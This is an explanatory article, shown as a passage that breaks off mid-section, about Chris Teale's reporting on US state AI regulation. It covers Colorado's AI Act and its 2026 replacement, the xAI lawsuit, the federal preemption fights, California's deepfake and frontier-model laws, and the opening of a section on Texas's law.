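# Chris Teale's reporting on state AI laws, from Colorado's AI Act to the fight over federal preemption

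## Who Chris Teale is and what he covers

Chris Teale is a journalist in the Washington, D.C., area who writes about how American state and local governments use and regulate technology. He is managing editor of Route Fifty, an online trade publication for people who work in those governments. GovExec, a news and marketing company that serves government officials and contractors, owns Route Fifty and several sister sites, some of which also carry his articles.

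Artificial intelligence is one of many subjects Teale covers. While he has been covering it, Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, delayed it in 2025, and repealed and replaced it in May 2026 before it had taken effect. Other states, including California and Texas, passed narrower laws, and Congress and President Donald Trump tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. Teale reports on these events without campaigning, and the opinions in his articles come from the officials, advocates and academics he quotes.

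### Career

Teale graduated from the University of East Anglia, in England, in 2013 and moved to the Washington area soon after, according to his author page at Utility Dive. He began in local news in Northern Virginia. According to Talking Biz News, a site that follows business journalists, he worked as a reporter, copy editor and photographer at the Alexandria Times and covered politics, business and crime in Arlington County for Local News Now. The site also lists sports outlets, including Bleacher Report and Soccer Wire.

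In February 2018 he joined Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication on urban technology from the publisher Industry Dive. According to a speaker biography from Smart Cities Connect, he covered ride-hailing, 5G, autonomous vehicles, and dockless bikes and scooters there. Companies put several of these on the streets before city officials had worked out the rules, and state legislators were later in roughly the same position with AI. He moved to Morning Consult, a polling and news company, as a technology reporter in 2021 and left in July 2022, as Ahmed reported in *Morning Consult tech reporter Teale departs* (2022).

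Teale's published biographies don't say when he joined Route Fifty. He had left Morning Consult by July 25, 2022, when he tweeted that followers should wait for news of his next job. GovExec's author archive includes a preview he wrote of government technology in 2024, so he started sometime between the summer of 2022 and the turn of 2024.

Teale was a reporter before he became managing editor. Alpha Events described him as a technology reporter in a biography for a conference in April 2024, and Route Fifty's staff list from about the same time placed him as a reporter, below two senior reporters. That November, GovExec (2024) announced that it had merged the editorial teams of Route Fifty and Nextgov/FCW, its site on federal technology, under one executive editor, Jessie Bur. A month later, Route Fifty (2024) told readers that it had a new focus on how state and local governments use technology,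 and gave Teale's email address for coverage suggestions. By the end of 2025, Teale was using the title of managing editor on Bluesky. He was probably promoted as part of the reorganization.

### Route Fifty and its readers

Route Fifty began in 2014 as the state and local channel of the magazine Government Executive and became a separate publication a year later. In 2023 it absorbed GCN, which had covered public-sector computing for nearly 40 years, according to Route Fifty's own history. In its guidelines for outside writers, Route Fifty describes its target audience as state and local "practitioners, managers and leaders", along with outsiders who deal with them.

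These readers may have to enforce an AI law, may have to obey it when their own agency uses AI, and may lose federal grants because of it. Teale's angle tends to reflect these concerns. When a group of U.S. senators released what the GovExec archive calls a "sprawling" roadmap for AI policy in 2024, the headline on his article was about grants for local election offices.

Teale shows the same interest in money in *Threat of AI law preemption has states on edge again* (2025), his Route Fifty article on a leaked draft of a presidential order against state AI laws. Near the top, he reported that the draft proposed withholding federal funds from states whose AI rules the administration deemed too onerous. Those funds included the $42 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which extends internet access. Teale often writes about BEAD, so regular readers already knew what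 states stood to lose.

In October 2025, Teale went to Denver for the annual conference of the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), whose members run state governments' computer systems. *State interest in AI regulations unlikely to die down soon, expert says* (2025), one of his Route Fifty articles from the conference, cites Chelsea Canada's breakdown of the year's AI bills by whom they would bind. Canada, of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), counted more than 450 bills on the private sector's use of AI and around 250 on government's own use, which would affect chief information officers' own offices. She said bills on government use had been more popular in earlier years but had fallen behind as state task forces reported back on how governments proposed to use the technology.

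The readership also affects whom Teale quotes. His December 2025 article quotes NCSL's president and president-elect and NASCIO's executive director, Doug Robinson, all of whom oppose federal interference. These organizations represent the people who read Route Fifty, and they have a stake in keeping the states' powers. The article gives less space to the other side, which includes lawmakers who argued that some state laws could stifle innovation and Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, who complained of "heavy handed" regulation.

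### Why states went first, and the vocabulary of their laws

States legislated on AI because Congress had passed no general law on it. By late September 2023, legislators in 31 states had introduced at least 191 AI bills that year, more than four times as many as in 2022, and 14 had become law, according to Axios' *States fill the AI legislation void left by Congress* (2023). Route Fifty's *After AI's busy 2024, expect more of the same next year* (2024) reported almost 700 proposals for 2024. Canada put the 2025 total at around 1,000 bills filed and around 100 enacted. The 2023 and 2024 counts come from BSA, a software industry group, and the 2025 count comes from NCSL, so the size of the increase is only approximate.

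Canada compared the pattern to data privacy, where many states had also written their own laws without a federal standard. Little had changed a year later. States were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to, according to CT Mirror's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026), an Associated Press story. In September 2026, *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) still described a "Washington stalemate" and pointed to a further motive: Democrats with presidential hopes had taken up public alarm about AI.

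Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from Colorado's 2024 AI Act. *Colorado Presses Pause on its AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, calls the act the first comprehensive U.S. law regulating AI. For an example that covers most of the vocabulary, suppose an employer in Denver buys software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants.

The company that built the software is the **developer**, and the employer that uses it is the **deployer**. Choosing whom to hire is a **consequential decision**, meaning one that significantly affects a person's access to things such as work, housing, credit, health care or education. Choosing a tenant and deciding on a loan application are also consequential decisions. PYMNTS's *Colorado Delays AI Act to June 2026; Businesses Get Breathing Room* gives a similar list. Software that makes such a decision, or is a substantial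 factor in making it, is a **high-risk AI system**. The ranking software is high-risk if the employer relies on its scores, but a program that only books interview rooms is not.

Suppose the software keeps ranking older applicants near the bottom, in breach of age discrimination law. This is **algorithmic discrimination**, which means unlawful differential treatment or impact on a protected group that results from the use of an AI system. Including "impact" makes the definition much broader, because it covers cases where nobody told the software to mark older people down. The software may have picked up the pattern from records of past hires, most of them young, and the employer may not know.

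The other terms describe ways Congress could limit state AI laws. **Preemption** is the displacement of state law by federal law, which would happen if Congress passed its own law on hiring software that overrode Colorado's. A **moratorium** would instead bar Colorado from enforcing its law for a set period, such as ten years. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, preemption replaces the state statute with a federal one, while a moratorium temporarily pauses the state's authority, leaves its statutes on the books and requires no federal standard. The Denver employer would therefore have to follow a federal rule under preemption, but would face no AI-specific rule under a moratorium until the ten years ran out.

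Everyday usage is looser than this. Teale's December 2025 article describes the ten-year moratorium that failed in Congress that summer as "a proposed federal preemption". According to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), the Great American AI Act, a draft bill of June 2026, would let the federal government preempt state AI laws for three years, which mixes the two ideas. It helps to check separately how long a proposal would block state laws and whether a federal rule would apply in the meantime.

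Critics use the word **patchwork** for differing state AI laws that a company working nationwide must satisfy at once. If the Denver employer also hires in two other states, one requiring a notice to every applicant and the other a yearly audit of the software, it has three sets of obligations for one product. The complaint is older than AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed how Congress has preempted state laws on new technologies and found that one of Congress's main goals was to keep conflicting state laws from fragmenting a national industry.

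### His articles on AI laws

Not every Route Fifty article is Teale's. Other reporters and outside contributors also write for the publication, and it republishes stories from other outlets. Copies of its articles can also omit the byline. For example, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) is an extract from a Route Fifty article and gives no author. It is safest to credit an article to Teale only if his name appears with it in an author archive or on the article's own page, or if he presented it as his work on his own account. Any other article is best credited to Route Fifty, even if it resembles his reporting.

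Nine articles on AI laws and policy pass that test. The latest, *Governors take major actions on AI* (Teale, 2026), is dated September 23, 2026. It covers executive orders by California Governor Gavin Newsom on AI oversight and Virginia Governor Abigail Spanberger on data center standards.

| Date | Headline | Subject | Where his name appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Election laws fighting AI deepfakes need to be targeted and adaptable, report says | Advice to states on faked election content | GCN archive |
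| Spring 2024 | Proposed federal AI roadmap would fund local election offices | Senators' AI plan | GovExec archive |
| May 2025 | House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation | Moratorium | Nextgov/FCW archive |
| June 2025 | Senate reconciliation bill text tweaks state AI regulation ban | Moratorium tied to federal funds | Nextgov/FCW archive |
| July 2025 | AI moratorium could return despite removal from 'Big, Beautiful Bill' | Moratorium's defeat | Nextgov/FCW archive |
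| October 2025 | State interest in AI regulations unlikely to die down soon, expert says | Trends in state bills | Teale's Bluesky feed |
| December 2025 | Threat of AI law preemption has states on edge again | Leaked draft order | Route Fifty archive |
| December 2025 | Trump AI preemption order likely to face legal challenges | Signed order | Route Fifty archive |
| September 2026 | Governors take major actions on AI | State executive orders | Route Fifty archive |

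The list is incomplete, with nothing from 2023 and only one article from 2026. An author archive shows only about twenty headlines at a time, and new ones replace the old. The sister sites carry only a selection of his work, which probably leans toward news from Washington. That may be why the 2025 moratorium takes up a third of the table.

Rules on AI make up a small share of Teale's coverage. Three of the archives give a better measure of that share than the table does, because they date from different times and do not overlap: GCN's from April 2024 and Route Fifty's from December 2025 and October 2026. Of their sixty headlines, four concern rules on AI and fifteen are labeled "Cybersecurity". Much of the rest is about broadband money, government websites, elections and mobile driver's licenses. Even the articles labeled "Artificial Intelligence" are mostly about something other than regulation.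 The October 2026 archive has five of them, and three are about where data centers should go, who pays for their power and how little the public likes them. The proportion is similar on Bluesky, where Teale posted links to 23 Route Fifty articles between October 6 and December 3, 2025, one of them about state AI laws.

Those numbers understate how much Teale covers disputes between Washington and the states, because he also reports on them outside AI. He posted in November 2025 that state laws against drones "may run up against federal preemption". The Nextgov/FCW archive has an article of his on House bills that would override state privacy laws, and another headline in Route Fifty's December 2025 archive is about state social media laws passed while Congress did nothing.

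Four other Route Fifty articles on state AI law do not appear in any of these archives: the review of 2024 cited above, the August 2025 article on Colorado's delay, the June 2026 article on the Great American AI Act, and *AI preemption 'top of mind' for state, local tech leaders* (2026), from January. Without a byline, they are evidence of what Route Fifty told its readers, but not of what Teale reported. Two articles that are certainly Teale's, from October and December 2025, mention Colorado's law, but only in a sentence or so each.

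## Colorado's AI Act: passage, delay and replacement

Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 to make companies check their software for discrimination before anyone lost a job or a home because of it. Two years of bargaining followed over how much checking companies should have to do and who should be liable for mistakes. Route Fifty covered the bargaining in August 2025, just after a deal had collapsed overnight.

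### What the 2024 law required

Suppose a 58-year-old woman applies for a job at the Denver employer, the ranking software gives her a low score, and the employer turns her down. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the employer and the software's developer would both have owed her "reasonable care" to protect her from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act tied this duty to specific tasks. If a company completed them, the law would have presumed that it had taken reasonable care, and the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise.

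The developer mostly had to disclose information. It had to tell the employer what kind of data it had used to train the software, the software's known limitations, how it had tested for discrimination and what it had done to reduce it. It also had to post a public summary of the high-risk systems it sold and how it managed their risks. If the developer found through its own testing that the software had probably discriminated, or received a credible report of this from a customer, it had 90 days to inform the attorney general and every known customer.

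The employer had more to do. It needed a risk management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the AI framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also had to write an impact assessment covering the software's purpose, the data that went in and came out, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and what the employer had done about that risk. The assessment was due when the employer started using the software, then every year, and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The employer also had to check once a year that the software wasn't discriminating.

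Before the decision, the employer would have had to tell the applicant that software would play a substantial part in it. If it rejected her, it would have had to state its principal reasons, how and how much the software had contributed, and the type and source of the data the software had used. She could then have corrected any wrong data and appealed, with a human reviewing the decision if technically feasible.

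She could not have sued under the act, because only the attorney general could enforce it, according to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking site. The maximum fine was $20,000 per violation (The Colorado Sun, 2025). To win damages, she would have needed a claim under existing discrimination law.

### Why Polis signed it with reservations

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, and it was to take effect on February 1, 2026. In a letter to legislators, quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, he described Colorado as "among the first in the country" to try to regulate the AI industry on such a scale. He worried about the effect on technology companies in the state and urged legislators to amend the law before it took effect.

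Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce the law, and state Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored it, joined Polis in a letter promising amendments to limit unintended consequences, according to an opinion piece in Colorado Politics (2025). The piece argued that the law would send investment and well-paid technology jobs to states with lighter rules. Because all three officials had promised amendments, companies had good reason to lobby over the new terms and less reason to spend money complying with the original law.

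The rewrite was hard to agree on. Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor, told the magazine Governing that one major disagreement was over which automated systems the law should cover, in an article excerpted in the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Inside the Controversy Over Colorado’s AI Law* (2025). An attempt to amend the law failed in the 2025 regular session, and so did a last-minute attempt to postpone it.

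### The deal that failed in August 2025

Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session that opened on August 21, 2025, and was called mainly to close a $750 million state budget gap caused by federal tax changes. The Colorado Sun reported that legislators seemed close to a deal with consumer advocates and the technology industry by the night of Sunday, August 24. The deal had collapsed by Monday morning, and that afternoon Rodriguez gave up and postponed the negotiations until 2026.

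The deal collapsed over liability. According to Route Fifty, the changes would have made developers and deployers jointly liable for any discrimination that consumers experienced. If the rejected applicant proved that her low score came from unlawful age discrimination and a court awarded her $100,000, joint liability in its usual legal sense would let her collect the whole sum from either company, and the two companies would then divide the cost between themselves. Route Fifty did not say whether the deal went that far, but it reported that developers would have had to bear some of the cost even though they never interact with the consumer directly.

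One argument for the provision is that the developer chose the training data, and an employer that buys the finished product may be unable to find the flaw. Rodriguez asked whether a company whose system decides who gets hired should "ever be held to account". The Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the provision "harmful" and told legislators to vote against it, warning that it would raise legal risks for all businesses and reduce AI development in the state.

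Rodriguez blamed the technology industry for the collapse. He said consumer groups, educators, labor and business had reached a compromise, but the industry decided overnight that it preferred to go back to the 2024 law. Titone gave the Sun a similar explanation, saying that big technology companies "do not want any liability". But both sponsored the legislation, and neither Route Fifty nor the Sun quoted a technology company explaining its objections. Rodriguez's claim that business had agreed to the compromise is also hard to reconcile with the Chamber's warning, since the state's main business lobby opposed the liability terms.

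Still, his account makes sense. Under the 2024 law, only the attorney general could seek fines against a developer, and the developer had a presumption in its favor if it had done the required paperwork. Joint liability would have exposed it to damages for decisions its customers made. A delay also gave the industry another session to weaken the law or get it repealed, as Oduro (2025), a defender of the law, pointed out in *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby’s Power*.

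The bill was left with only a new start date for the law, June 30, 2026. The House approved the delay 48 to 14 and the Senate 29 to 3, and all but two of the votes against came from Democrats who wanted no delay. Titone, a cosponsor, took her name off the bill once it only postponed the law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law Delay Keeps Employers Guessing What’s Ahead* (2025), Polis signed it on August 28, and joint liability might return in a later revision.

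### How Route Fifty told the story

Route Fifty's article on the special session has no byline, so it can't be credited to Teale. He does not appear to have written an article devoted to Colorado's law in 2024 or 2026, and Route Fifty republished its May 2026 article on the replacement bill from Colorado Newsline.

The August article opens with the failure to agree and the new date. It then gives Rodriguez's hopeful remarks about the delay, a summary of the law, his account of how the deal failed, the Chamber's objection and Rodriguez's reply to his opponents. Next, it quotes Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group, who welcomed the delay as a "constructive step" and said the proposed deal "fell short". It ends with comments from Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that supported the law.

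The article quotes supporters of regulation at far greater length than critics, with about 155 words from Rodriguez and 95 from Hall, against about 60 from Pensyl and 25 from the Chamber. This is partly because Rodriguez led the negotiations and had the most to say about them. But the article also states as fact, outside quotation marks, that "Big Tech companies" torpedoed the deal over liability, which was Rodriguez's version of events. Hall sent his remarks before the session, when he was urging legislators not to strip out "meaningful oversight", so they are not a response to the deal. The article gives no consumer group's view of the liability terms.

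Its summary of the law is broadly accurate but imprecise about who owed which duties to whom. It mentions reporting requirements "on developers to consumers", but the employer would have had to provide most of the notices and explanations our applicant received. It also omits the fines and the attorney general's exclusive power to enforce the law. Without those details, it is hard to see why liability to consumers would have been such a large change.

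Teale also leaves out some of the politics. He reports that the delay passed "easily" but doesn't mention that a group of Democrats voted against it, that one of its original sponsors abandoned it, or that there was a dispute over which systems to cover. He also omits a point that would clearly interest Route Fifty's readers. MeriTalk SLG, a rival publication on state and local technology, reported that local governments as well as businesses had raised concerns about compliance costs.

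### A lawsuit and a working group

When talks among legislators stalled again, Polis appointed the Colorado AI Policy Work Group to recommend a new approach. Its members included Loren Furman, chief executive of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, according to another Governing article, excerpted in the chamber's *Colorado Revamps Landmark AI Law* (2026). The group's draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), appeared in March and would have replaced the 2024 law entirely.

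The wording that Polis released assigned liability differently. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the developer would be liable if its tool discriminated while the deployer was using it as designed, and the deployer would be liable if it had modified the tool or used it in a way the developer hadn't intended. Our applicant would therefore have had to find out how the employer used the software before she knew which company to pursue.

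On April 9, 2026, xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser in federal court in Denver over the 2024 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* summarizes the company's six constitutional claims. xAI argued that the law violated free speech because it would push developers to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. The law's definition of algorithmic discrimination also contained an exemption that let an employer use AI to widen its pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that this exemption wrote discrimination into law and violated equal protection.

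The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. According to the National Law Review, this was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which names Colorado's law. The department argued that employers would inevitably find differences between groups in their software's results and, for fear of liability, would adjust the software until the differences disappeared. Against this, the law's definition of discrimination covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, but employers would have had to judge what was unlawful without any court ruling to go by, and the department's argument rested on that uncertainty. No judge has yet ruled on the dispute.

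Weiser and the other parties agreed to a pause, and on April 27 a magistrate judge barred him from starting any enforcement or investigation under the law. The order also covers any replacement that legislators passed in the same session. It lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case goes on.

### The replacement, SB 26-189

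Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026, about six weeks before the old law was due to take effect. The new law replaces the risk management programs, annual bias reviews and impact assessments with a narrower set of notices and disclosures, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026). It also drops the general duty of reasonable care and the reports of discrimination to the attorney general. Rodriguez sponsored the bill, and Titone's name is also on it. Furman, who worked on the compromise, expected other states to use it as a model.

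The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The 2024 law required only that the output help with the decision and be capable of changing it. A job applicant's score would meet either test if the employer relied on it. If the employer glanced at the score but would have rejected the applicant anyway, the 2024 law might have applied, but the new one would not.

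From January 1, 2027, the employer must still tell applicants that it uses such software, but a prominent public notice, such as a link near the application form, is enough. If it rejects the applicant, it has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the software's part in it. It no longer has to give its principal reasons. The applicant must ask for details such as the software's name and the sources of her data, some of which the old law would have required the employer to provide automatically. The software's developer must give the employer enough information to answer her.

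She can also correct factual errors in her data, though not the score itself, and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The employer has to provide that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could be a large exception when thousands of people apply for one job. But the new law is stricter than the old one about what counts as a review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply default to the software's output.

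The Colorado General Assembly created no new right to sue but stated that both developers and deployers can be liable under existing state discrimination law. A court divides the fault between them. If it finds the developer 70 percent responsible for the applicant's $100,000 loss and the employer 30 percent, the developer owes $70,000 and the employer owes $30,000. The bill does not create joint liability, so she can't collect the whole amount from either company unless existing law already allows it. The developer owes nothing if the employer used the software in a way the developer neither intended nor marketed. The bill also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a developer with more bargaining power generally can't push its share onto the employer.

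Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review requirements. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed. This doesn't apply to knowing or repeated violations. The bill gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, based on an estimate that the work will take 0.4 of a full-time position. That is very little for a law that covers so many organizations. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* that it applies to nonprofits and has no exemption for small organizations.

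### Objections, draft rules and the stay

Colorado's narrower law did not satisfy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, which issued a proposed policy statement in the summer of 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) argues that the agency's objection still applies to the new version. However, the objection seems to have been based on the old law. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that month on a federal proposal, probably the same one, that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination after the state had repealed it. SB 26-189 has no such ban of its own, so it is debatable how much of the objection still applies. A policy statement also cannot void a state law by itself.

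Companies were more concerned with the attorney general's rules, which are due by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. Weiser's office published a first draft on August 11. According to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, the draft set out when software "materially influences" a decision, what a rejected person must be told and what a proper human review involves, and it extended some duties to "midstream" developers. The office had planned to circulate a revised draft by September 23, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, but the revision is dated October 6.

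At the public hearing on October 26, business groups asked for more time and consumer groups for tougher rules. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies should have at least twelve months after the final rules come out. Weiser's office had kept the January date and offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw objected that this promise was not binding and did not define those violations. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in urging stronger rules. By early December, there was no sign that the office had adopted final rules.

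The final rules also matter to the lawsuit. The April order gives xAI 28 days to request its injunction after "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation that may replace" it. HR Dive (2026) took this to mean that a replacement law alone would start the 28 days, which would have put the deadline in June. But the court's docket showed no such request by mid-November, which suggests that the parties are waiting for the rules. If the office adopts them on the last permitted day, xAI will have until January 29, 2027, to file its request.

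The law may take effect weeks or months before anyone can enforce it. If the Denver employer rejects our applicant in January and tells her nothing, it will have broken the law, but as the order is worded, Weiser's office could not open an investigation. The order does not stop her from suing under the state's existing discrimination law, but she would first have to find out that software had scored her.

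## Narrower laws: California, Texas, deepfakes and chatbots

Most states have legislated on a single problem, while Colorado tried to cover hiring, housing, credit and health care with one law. In his December 2025 article for Route Fifty on the leaked draft order, Teale wrote that states had acted either through "sweeping legislation" or "on an issue-by-issue basis". He gave Colorado as his example of sweeping legislation and listed chatbots, health care, elections and financial services as the separate issues.

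Teale was less clear about California. In the same sentence as his description of Colorado, he wrote that Governor Gavin Newsom had "signed legislation to that end in September", which seems to count California among the states with sweeping laws. He didn't name the law, but it was probably SB 53, which deals with one kind of risk and puts most of its duties on a handful of companies.

Lawyers and trade groups also disagree about which laws are comprehensive. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) calls Texas the third state with a comprehensive AI law, after Colorado and Utah. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, call it the second, and IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* counts California too and calls Texas the fourth. The Texas law is hard to classify because it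 applies to nearly every industry but forbids very little.

The narrow approach was already gaining ground when Teale drew his distinction. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex in October 2025 that laws aimed at particular uses might be more successful because the technology changes so quickly. Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination that year. There were exceptions, such as a Colorado-style bill with independent audits that New York's Senate passed, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an overview by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups.

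### Election deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video of someone saying or doing something that never happened. Teale wrote about their use in campaigns in *Election laws fighting AI deepfakes need to be targeted and adaptable* (spring 2024). He began with a robocall that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire voters to sit out the primary. The League of Women Voters and three voters had sued the political consultant and two telecom companies they held responsible.

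Teale used the case to introduce a report by a center-left nonprofit, NewDEAL Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Elections*. It advised officials to rehearse their response to fake content before an election, to react quickly when it appeared and to warn the voters most likely to see it. It also wanted rules to stop campaigns' and official sites' chatbots from misleading voters. For laws on campaign material, it recommended that legislators:

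- define AI-generated content clearly, and also cover fakes made with older tools such as Photoshop
- require disclaimers, or ban deepfakes that lack one
- limit the rules to material that a reasonable person would take for real
- exempt satire and genuine news coverage
- give candidates a fast way to get a court order against illegal material

The group also wanted states to re-evaluate their laws regularly as the technology changed, which is the "adaptable" part of Teale's headline.

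Teale's summary leaves out the reasonable-person test, which would do much to keep a law targeted. He also wrote that laws should be "focused on the new technology", which is hard to reconcile with the advice to cover Photoshop.

The First Amendment objection is that a law against manipulated political content can also punish jokes and criticism. Teale reported this as a risk that careful drafting could avoid. Debbie Cox Bultan, NewDEAL's chief executive and the only person he interviewed for the article, said legislators must be "smart, targeted and thoughtful", but she thought labels were not enough and wanted enforcement with "teeth". Teale quoted nobody who thought such laws were unconstitutional in principle.

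On September 17, 2024, Newsom signed AB 2839, which barred people from distributing deceptive media about candidates around elections. Kohls, who made AI-generated videos, sued the same day. He argued that everyone who saw his videos could sue him, from 120 days before an election to 60 days after it, according to the court's October 2024 order in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", the Associated Press (2024) reported. In August 2025 he struck it down because it discriminated by "content, viewpoint, and speaker", according to Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025).

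Mendez ruled against a second California law, AB 2655, which put duties on platforms that carry deepfakes. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he found it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. California appealed, and both sides filed briefs on AB 2655 in early 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page from the plaintiff's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

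AB 2839 was broader than NewDEAL had advised. The group had suggested penalties for campaigns, political action committees and people they paid, but California let any person sue someone like Kohls. A narrower law might still have failed. Mendez objected that California had singled out speech for its content, which any law on deepfakes of candidates does to some extent.

By August 2026, 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, Maryland bans them all year, and the rest require disclosure. Courts struck down Hawaii's and California's laws on First Amendment grounds. Both states have since turned to laws that aren't specific to elections. California now requires disclosures on AI-generated images, and Hawaii has banned deepfakes in ads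 without the subject's consent.

Most of the 29 laws are therefore of the milder kind, but a law can be in effect without having survived a challenge. Kohls and a state legislator have also sued over Minnesota's law. Meanwhile, campaigns have begun using the technology. In *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, Dale Leal (2026) reported in late October that observers had identified more than 200 AI-made ads and that no federal rule governed their use.

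### California's laws on catastrophic risk

Teale does not appear to have written an article on SB 1047 or SB 53. Both bills dealt with frontier models, the most powerful AI models, and the risk that one might contribute to a disaster. Teale did cover Newsom's later executive order on AI oversight.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Its supporters worried about AI that could help someone develop biological weapons or escalate a nuclear war, while opponents thought the bill would drive innovation out of the state, according to Fortune (2024). Newsom objected that the bill would impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions (California Governor's Office, 2024). His objection amounts to an argument for regulating AI by how people use it, as Colorado had chosen to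 do four months earlier.

Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a less strict successor. The law still sorts AI systems by size rather than use, so it doesn't address his main objection. But it mostly requires companies to disclose how they are handling the risks, which probably made it easier to sign.

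The law took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimated that five to eight companies met these thresholds, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Each of these companies must publish a plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the possibility that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The company must update its plan every year and report its risk assessments to the state, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). It must also publish transparency reports, notify the state of critical safety incidents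 and protect employees who raise concerns, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains.

In the earlier example, ranking software scored a Denver job applicant low because of her age. If the software ran on an OpenAI model, SB 53 would apply to OpenAI, but OpenAI's plan wouldn't have to mention hiring, and the employer would have no duties under the law. Colorado's 2024 law, by contrast, applied even to a small company's software if it helped decide who got the job.

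The two harms also call for different methods. Biased decisions are common enough to measure. An auditor can compare the scores of older and younger applicants, and a court can compensate the person who lost the job. A disaster that kills more than 50 people would be rare, and no state wants to wait for several before writing a standard, so SB 53 relies on plans and early warnings. But each company largely decides what goes into its own plan, so it can comply fully and still take too much risk.

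The size threshold may also miss dangerous models. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that more efficient training could produce riskier models with less computing power. To address this, the law requires a state agency to report each year, starting in 2027, on whether the thresholds need to change.

Other states have copied the approach. New York amended its own law to match California's closely, and Illinois legislators passed a bill that also requires outside audits from 2028. OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills, endorsed that one, according to Engine. Engine objects that rules written for the largest models still affect the startups that build products on them.

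### Texas and proof of intent

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, introduced the first version of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act just before Christmas 2024. It "borrowed heavily" from Colorado's law, according to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*. Critics warned that it could "stall" American progress in AI, Meyer (2025) reported in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*. The bill, *Texas House Bill HB1709* (Capriglione, 2025), defined algorithmic discrimination by a system's effect, as any condition in which a deployed AI system "creates an unlawful discrimination".

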